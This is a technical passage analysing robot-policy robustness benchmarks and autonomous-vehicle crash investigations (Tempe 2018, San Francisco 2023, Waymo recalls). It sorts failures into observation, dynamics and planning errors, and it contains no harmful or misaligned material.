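ASAP also avoids one kind of sensing error by not giving the policy an estimate of the robot's position in the room, so drift in such an estimate cannot affect the robot's behavior. The policy receives only joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation rate, the direction of gravity, its own recent commands and a clock. It therefore cannot detect when the robot has moved off course. Errors in the joint sensors and the gyroscope remain, and replaying actions does not measure how much harm they do.

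In their study of cars on ice, Gu and colleagues concluded that prediction accuracy alone does not show how useful a learned dynamics model is for training, and that the policies it produces must also be tested. In a substitution test, "corrected physics" should therefore mean physics in which the policy behaves as it does on the real machine, including when it fails.

### Moving the camera and leaving the physics alone

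In much robot manipulation, the policy works from camera images rather than a list of object positions. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks of this kind, such as picking up a named can of soup. Most policies tested on it learn by copying demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but they face the same problem of acting on misleading input. LIBERO-Plus repeats the tasks with changes to the camera's viewpoint, the lighting, the background textures, the image noise, the layout of the objects, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. It does not change friction, mass or motor strength.

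Li and colleagues ran three policies on 100 variants of each change except changes in wording. None of the policies was trained on altered images. The table gives the success rate, in percent, for one training run of each policy.

| Condition | Diffusion Policy | ACT | Flow-matching policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged tasks | 86 | 67 | 82 |
| Camera viewpoint | 30 | 8 | 6 |
| Image noise | 25 | 20 | 19 |
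| Background texture | 16 | 19 | 26 |
| Lighting | 36 | 32 | 44 |
| Object layout | 65 | 44 | 60 |
| Arm's starting pose | 47 | 44 | 46 |
| All six changes | 37 | 28 | 34 |

Changes to the viewpoint, noise, texture or lighting affect only the image, so the policy misreads a scene whose true state is familiar. A new layout or starting pose changes the true state itself, so even a policy that reads the image perfectly may choose the wrong action. The three policies' average success rates are 27%, 20% and 24% over the four image changes, and 56%, 44% and 53% over the two state changes. Misreading a familiar scene therefore appears to cause many of the failures, but this evidence is only suggestive because the benchmark does not make its changes equally difficult.

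Fei and colleagues found that a second camera on the arm's wrist makes models much less sensitive to changes in the outside camera's view. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% on the unchanged tasks to 59.7% when the outside viewpoint changed, while a version without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. When they replaced the outside camera's images with black frames, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. When both cameras' images were black, success was close to zero.

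Their language test shows why insensitivity can be a misleading measure of robustness. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points when the instructions were reworded. But on one set of tasks it did about as well with no instructions at all, and its success fell almost to zero when the instructions specified a different object in the same scene. Like the tank controller that never read its thermometer, the model was little affected by changes in the signal because it made little use of it.

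Newer policies do much better than the three in the table. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeds in 96.75% of the standard tasks and 80.03% of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants without extra training. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a policy that expresses its movements in a local frame chosen from its observations, so that the same grasp needs similar commands from different viewpoints. Its success rate is 98.3% with changed lighting, 69.7% with a changed camera and 66.0% with a changed starting pose, so camera and starting pose are still the hardest changes for this policy. The steep losses in the table therefore come from those three policies and their training data, and much of the gap can be closed.

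### Contact and speed compared with vision

These studies link failures in legged robots to physics errors and failures in camera-equipped arms to sensing errors. However, each study could detect only the kinds of error it was designed to test, so this pattern may not hold generally.

| Study | Task | What the policy observes | What the experiment varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Pushing a puck | Joint sensors, and the puck's position from motion capture | Noise, timing, friction and mass in training |
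| Gao and colleagues | Agile humanoid motions | Joint sensors and gyroscope | The simulator's physics |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Drone racing | A position estimated from a camera and an inertial sensor | The state estimate and the aerodynamics |
| Fei and colleagues, Li and colleagues | Tabletop manipulation | Camera images | Images, layout, starting pose and, in Fei's study, instructions |

Only the drone study varied sensing and physics separately on the same trained controllers, and either error alone was enough to make the alternative controllers fail. Peng's arm got the puck's position from motion capture, so it did not have to find the puck in an image, and the LIBERO-Plus arms were not tested with unfamiliar friction coefficients.

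There are still physical reasons to expect a difference. A humanoid in mid-jump cannot push against the ground, so it cannot correct an error in its take-off force until it lands. Sliding contact is hard to model because friction can vary across a single surface, as Peng and colleagues point out. An arm that slowly lifts a can has time to correct its motion, and its joint controllers absorb part of an error in mass, but it may never recover from reaching for the wrong place. To test this explanation, researchers could add changes in friction, object mass and motor strength to LIBERO-Plus, both alone and in combination with the image changes. They could set the size of each change so that it reduces a reference policy's success rate by the same proportion.

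### Delay and drift

Two common faults are hard to classify as either sensing or dynamics errors. One is delay. A late rangefinder reading acts like a false one, as described earlier, and if the brakes engage equally late instead, the robot stops in the same place.

The tank gives the general form. With a thermometer one step late, the controller applies −k times the previous temperature deviation. With a heater one step late, it computes the right command, but the command that reaches the tank is again −k times the previous deviation. Both give

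x_next = ax − kx_previous,

so no record of temperatures alone can tell them apart. The delay can also be serious. For the unstable tank with a = 1.2, the best controller without a delay had k = 1.2. With one step of delay, any k of 1 or more is unstable, and at k = 1.2 the swings in temperature grow by almost 10% per step.

A substitution test classifies a delay as a sensing error or a dynamics error depending on which part the engineer repairs. Fast motion capture removes a sensor's delay but leaves the motors' delay in place. ASAP's correction would treat a motor's delay as a physics error. Peng and colleagues represented latency as a random time between actions and listed it among the dynamics parameters, although they discussed its effect together with sensor noise. Timestamps on each reading, command and motor response can show where a delay arises. In Swift, the delay between sensing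 and acting is 40 ms, during which a drone at 100 km/h travels 1.1 m.

The other fault is drift, the slow growth of error in an estimated position. Drift is an observation error, but the robot's motion helps cause it. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that fast flight blurs the camera image, which makes the estimator lose the features it was tracking. Swift corrects for this by using the gates as landmarks. A filter estimates how far the position has drifted and how fast the drift is growing, then subtracts both. The training reward also favours keeping the next gate in view, so the policy learns to fly in a way that improves its measurements.

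A change in dynamics can directly cause a sensing error. For example, a robot may measure distance by counting the turns of its wheels. If the wheels lock on a wet floor for one 0.05-second step while the robot slides toward a wall at 2 m/s, the count misses 0.1 m, and from then on the robot believes it is 0.1 m farther from the wall than it is. Drying the floor fixes both the weak braking and the wrong distance, while giving the robot the true distance fixes only the distance. If the engineer dries the floor first, the sensor appears to have contributed nothing to the failure, even though a sensor that measured distance directly would have stayed accurate.

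## Perception, prediction and control errors in autonomous vehicle failures

Investigators cannot rerun a crash on a public road with one error removed, as an engineer can with a robot's failure, so they have to work from the vehicle's logs. In two crashes of automated cars, the driving systems had separate stages, so the logs recorded what each stage produced and when.

| Stage | What it produces | Example of an error | Kind of error |
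|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Position, speed and class of nearby objects | A pedestrian classified as a vehicle | Observation |
| Localization and mapping | The car's own position, and stored features of the road | A lane edge mislabelled on the map | Observation |
| Prediction | Likely paths of other road users | A forecast that a walking pedestrian will stand still | Dynamics |
| Planning | A path and a speed for the car | Driving into flood water that the sensors have detected | Often neither |
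| Control | Steering and brake commands | Braking for a dry road on a wet one | Dynamics |

A wrong forecast of what other road users will do counts as a dynamics error because they are part of the car's environment. The next state includes where a pedestrian goes, so a system that predicts this wrongly has the wrong transition kernel. But if a model treats the pedestrian's intention as a hidden part of the current state, the same mistake becomes a state estimation error.

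A planning error can occur even when the system knows the true state and has an accurate model. In that case the fault is in the policy, and making it robust to false sensor readings or changed dynamics would not fix it.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the system classified the woman and what path it predicted for her.

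| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the SUV |
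| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The first error was in perception. Radar detected the woman when the SUV was about 108 m away, and the system tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

The prediction stage made the wrong label much more harmful. It based its forecasts on an object's class and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. In POMDP terms, each change reset the system's belief. If the SUV hit the woman near the middle of its lane, she had covered roughly 30 feet in 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 m/s. Two positions a second apart would have been enough to estimate that speed whatever her label, and a straight-line forecast would have put her in the SUV's path.

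A correct label might also have been enough, but this is less certain because the system did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their speed that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its planning rules suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms and give the operator time to act. After that second, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then, hard braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

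The logged speeds allow a rough estimate of each error's effect. Uber limited automatic deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, and ignoring brake delay, the SUV needed about 42 m to stop. It was a little under 50 m away 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct forecast then could have prevented the crash without any change to the braking rules.

The car was about 22 m from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash. Braking immediately within the same limits would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, and braking under that limit would have lowered the impact speed to about 24 mph.

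Volvo and Uber each simulated the crash afterward, according to the NTSB. Volvo tested its factory emergency braking, which Uber had disabled whenever its own system was driving. With ideal sensors, the SUV avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber tested its software from September 2018, which classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time.

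Volvo's rerun replaced the entire driving system, and Uber's tested its revised software as a whole, so neither isolated the effect of a single fault. Uber's changes after the crash included keeping an object's history when its class changed, allowing for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and ending the one-second delay.

The official probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than any of these errors. She was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

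### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an attached technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into one timeline.

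Before the first impact, the Cruise car's perception system had correctly tracked the woman and classified her as a pedestrian. The first clear error was in prediction. About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the forecast paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The system checked whether either path would conflict with its own route, but not whether they would conflict with each other.

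The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and the Cruise car's tracking of her then became intermittent. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The car sent steering and braking commands only 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified object in its way, and slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

The investigators disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that it had to begin braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in the lane. Koopman concludes that the car could have avoided her, but only by responding instantly. Exponent also writes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 m away and needed about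 7 m to stop at the average deceleration it later achieved, so it could have stopped in time even after a full second of delay.

The dragging had different causes. The car used its latest record of nearby objects to determine where it had been hit. The lidar (laser ranging) sensors used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the system placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. This triggered a move to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it started to move again 0.05 seconds after stopping.

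Both mistakes are observation errors, one from live sensors and one from a stored map. Exponent calls the side-impact judgement the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. But by its account of the rules, correcting either one would apparently have kept the car still. Similarly, removing either error saved the braking robot with a faulty rangefinder and a slippery floor. Which error to call the root cause is therefore partly a matter of convention.

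The system in Tempe misclassified the pedestrian but had a usable position for her, whereas in San Francisco the position error mattered more than the classification error. Exponent found that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the system treats every non-vehicle object as a person.

Koopman also criticizes the car's planning. He argues that it should not have moved without a remote operator's approval, because it had recent evidence that a pedestrian had probably been hit and then lost from tracking. This rule would have worked despite both observation errors. He also notes that the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, before the Nissan hit her. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, but the car had correctly predicted that she would be clear in time,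 so any error here was in planning alone.

The car eventually stopped because the woman's body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, it might have driven on for up to 100 feet. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the system never classified or tracked them after the impact.

### One crash under several coding rules

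These two crashes give different answers depending on how an analyst assigns a cause.

| Coding rule | Tempe collision | San Francisco collision | San Francisco dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error in the driving system | Perception | Prediction | Perception |
| Failed component | None found | None found | None found |
| Last stage to add to the harm | Planning (delayed braking) | Perception and planning (late response) | Planning (moving off) |
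| Main cause named by investigators | Distracted operator | The Nissan's collision with the pedestrian | Wrong judgement of a side impact |

None of the three cases would have a technical cause listed in a database that recorded only failed parts, and two would be attributed to people in a database of official causes. Larger sets of records have the same problem, and their entries usually contain far less detail.

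### Disengagement reports

California requires companies that test automated cars on its public roads to report each disengagement, when either the system stops driving or the test driver takes over. Companies briefly describe the reason in their own words. *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) analyses 621 reports from 2014 to 2018, covering 3.7 million miles. It divides software causes into perception, motion planning, controls and communications, and recommends that regulators develop standard terms for errors of perception, judgement and action.

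*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) cites a study in which "planning discrepancy" accounted for 41% of disengagements. That category includes poor localization, which is an observation error, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how often planning fails. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that even a report of incorrect route planning may describe sound planning software that received inaccurate sensor data.

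*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) used text analysis to extract the causes of disengagements from the reports. It found that test drivers initiated more than 80% of disengagements, either because they were uncomfortable with a manoeuvre or as a precaution. When the system was at fault, the main causes were problems in perception, localization and mapping, planning, and control. The method also identified specific faults, such as a wrong speed command, which are more useful to engineers than broad categories.

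When a driver takes over early, investigators cannot learn whether the car would have crashed. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reviews earlier work in which disengagements by the system became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of takeovers by drivers stayed high. Changes in these rates are hard to interpret because the rates can fall without the car becoming safer. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* explains, drivers may intervene less because they have come to trust the car, and a company may change the threshold at which its system gives up control. The lowest rate for any company in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles.

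The recorded causes are very different for disengagements linked to crashes. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched California crash records from 2015 to 2019 with disengagement reports and found 41 such cases, none with a perception, hardware or software problem as the recorded cause. If these were a random sample of crash-linked disengagements and the records were accurate, the true share caused by such problems would be below about 7% with 95% confidence.

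The records are not detailed enough to support that conclusion. The researchers had to create their own categories from the companies' descriptions, and some disengagements appeared only in the collision reports. For disengagements attributed to a reckless road user, the files did not always show whether the system or the driver had ended automated driving. An entry that attributes a disengagement to another driver can also leave out an error in the car's prediction of what that driver would do. If the Tempe crash had appeared in such a file, it might have counted as a manual disengagement, because the operator grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

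Crash counts by type can also hide errors. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* reports that rear-end collisions are the most frequent type, and describes a common pattern in which an automated car stops suddenly and another vehicle hits it. The driver behind may be legally at fault, but a false detection could have caused the stop. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had in autonomous mode before the fatal Tempe crash, 33 involved another vehicle hitting the test car. The test car hit something in only two, a bent bollard in one and a parked car in the other, after the operator swerved. Those counts gave little indication that the system could fail to predict a pedestrian's path, as it did in Tempe.

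### Recalls and investigations, 2025 and 2026

Recall reports describe software faults more directly. Manufacturers write them, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, publishes them. Several recent ones concern Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still on or its stop arm was still out. Because the cars had responded to the bus, the fault seems to lie in the decision to move rather than in detecting the bus, although a car that lost sight of the signals could have behaved the same way.

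NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a failure in which perception worked. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove on. The planner may have given too little weight to a danger the system had correctly assessed, or the system may have underestimated the effect of deep water on a car, which would be a dynamics error. The report's field for the cause is blank, so it does not settle which of these happened.

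NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that entered closed construction zones on freeways. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars did not recognize ramp closure signs, which suggests a perception error. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes the defect to giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording does not specify whether planning, perception or both failed, and the cause field is blank in this report too. The new software improves recognition, changes the priorities and lowers the speed near construction, so even if it fixed the problem completely, the result would not show which fault mattered most.

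The vehicle numbers in these reports count every vehicle that used the defective software, so they don't measure how often the errors happen. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 1,212 affected systems, and the flood and construction recalls list 3,791 and 3,871. Each report gives the share with the defect as 100% because all the listed vehicles used that software.

Some cases fit none of the usual categories well. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. If the SUV blocked the view, the sensors could have been accurate and still not detected the child. The car's error, if it made one, would then be driving too fast when a child could be hidden from view. This is a problem of planning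 under partial observability, and a more accurate sensor in the same position would not have helped.

### Road grip, attacks and end-to-end policies

None of these records lists a wrong model of the tyres or the road as a cause of a crash. In Tempe the road was dry, and police estimated that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g, well above the 0.71 g that Uber's software allowed. But grip failures are rare partly because companies avoid the conditions in which such errors would matter. Uber did not test in heavy rain or snow, and Waymo's interim remedy for the flood defect was to keep its cars away from roads at high risk of flooding.

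The errors in these files also differ from the small, bounded attacks that observation-robust policies usually train against. In Tempe, the harmful error was a change of label, which a limit on position errors would not have covered. Nobody caused these errors deliberately, and several came from fixed rules or map data that would produce the same mistake under the same conditions. They are closer to the unknown but fixed errors in the earlier six-case table than to the adversarial ones.

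Stage-by-stage tracing works less well for an end-to-end policy, in which one neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking commands. Such a network may not produce a separate label or forecast to log. If it failed to brake for a pedestrian, an investigator could not tell from the commands alone whether it had failed to detect her or had predicted her path incorrectly. To find out, the investigator would have to replay the scene in a simulator and vary her appearance and movement separately.
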